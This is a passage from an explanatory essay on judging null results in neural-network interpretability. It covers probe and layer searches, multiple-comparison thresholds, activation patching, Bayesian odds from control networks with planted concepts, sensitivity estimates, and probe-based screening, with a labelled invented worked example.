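Varying the probe, the layer and the inputs reduces the chance of missing a concept because it was in a different format or place. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a search can fail because researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a single linear direction, that this direction is the same in every context and throughout a text, and that it lies within one layer. The survey adds that a concept may have more than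 one representation. A thorough search would therefore include nonlinear probes, probes that combine layers, and separate tests for different contexts.

More attempts also produce more false alarms. Three kinds of probe on 32 layers make 96 tests. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Researchers should run the whole search on the control networks too, use those results to set a threshold, and treat the search as a single test.

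Amnesic probing cannot follow a failed linear probe, because the probe has found no direction to remove. Researchers can instead run the network on two inputs that differ only in the concept and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, those activations carried the difference in a form the network could use, even if no probe could decode it. The test has to replace only part of a layer, such as the activations at one word, because replacing a whole layer would make every later layer compute exactly what it computed for the other input.

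Harding points out that inputs differing in only one abstract property are hard to find, so other differences could cause a change in output. This is less of a problem for a claim of absence, because if copying all the differences changes nothing, the property is unlikely to have mattered there either. Two effects could still cancel out, or another part of the network could compensate. Researchers can check for compensation by replacing several parts together, which is much easier in a network than in a brain.

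### An invented example

Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a network has a certain concept. The team plants the concept in 20 control networks, and its probe finds it in 19. In 20 networks without the concept, the probe gives one false alarm. The probe then fails to find the concept in the network being tested.

The estimated sensitivity is 19/20, or 0.95, and the estimated false-positive rate is 1/20, or 0.05. The prior odds are 0.25, so the odds after the null result are

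0.25 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.013,

which is a probability of about 1%. This assumes that the concept would look to the probe much as it does in the control networks. If there is a 30% chance that a naturally learned version has a format the probe cannot read, the odds are

0.25 × (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.084,

and the probability is about 8%. No number of similar control networks would reduce that 30%, because the team planted the concept in all of them. It would need controls that had learned the concept in a more natural way.

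Twenty networks also give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. With 19 successes in 20 networks, the 95% confidence interval is 75% to almost 100%. If sensitivity were 75%, the probability that the representation is present despite the null result would be about 6% instead of 1%. Including the 30% chance of an unreadable format, it would be 11% instead of 8%. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95%, the team would need about 59 successes in a row. These figures hold only if the control networks are independent. Twenty copies of one network, trained on the same examples, might share a format and so provide little more evidence than a single copy.

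The team could learn more from a behavioural test than from further controls of the same kind. Suppose that networks with the concept pass the test 90% of the time and networks without it pass 20% of the time. Suppose also that the result does not depend on whether the probe can read the format. If the network fails, the probability that it has the concept falls from 8% to 1%. If it passes, the probability rises to about 27%, which is higher than before anyone ran the probe.

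If the team published only "we found no internal sign of the concept", readers could not make any of these calculations. They would need to know which layers and inputs the team tested, how it planted the concept, how often the probe detected the planted concept, and how often the probe raised a false alarm in clean networks. They could then choose their own value for the chance that the concept was in a format the probe could not read.

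### Cheap null results as a screen

Requiring all these checks for every null result would be impractical. Training a probe takes little work once researchers have stored a network's activations, but planting concepts and testing interventions can take a lot. Harding notes that intervening on every activation in a network is infeasible, and suggests using probes to choose which layers to study more closely.

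A probe that cannot prove absence can still be useful for screening. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 networks have a concept, and that the probe from the example, with its 30% chance of an unreadable format, tests them all. It will flag about 56 networks, including about 7 of the 10. About 0.3% of the 944 unflagged networks will have the concept, compared with 1% of all the networks. A team with time to examine only 60 networks closely would find far more of the 10 by using this probe than by choosing at random.

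About three networks with the concept would still be missed. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find good examples for research, but not if a single missed case could do serious harm. Screening layers within one network carries a similar risk. In BERT, a search limited to the layers where probes decoded parts of speech most accurately would have skipped layer 3, where removing part-of-speech information did some of the greatest damage.
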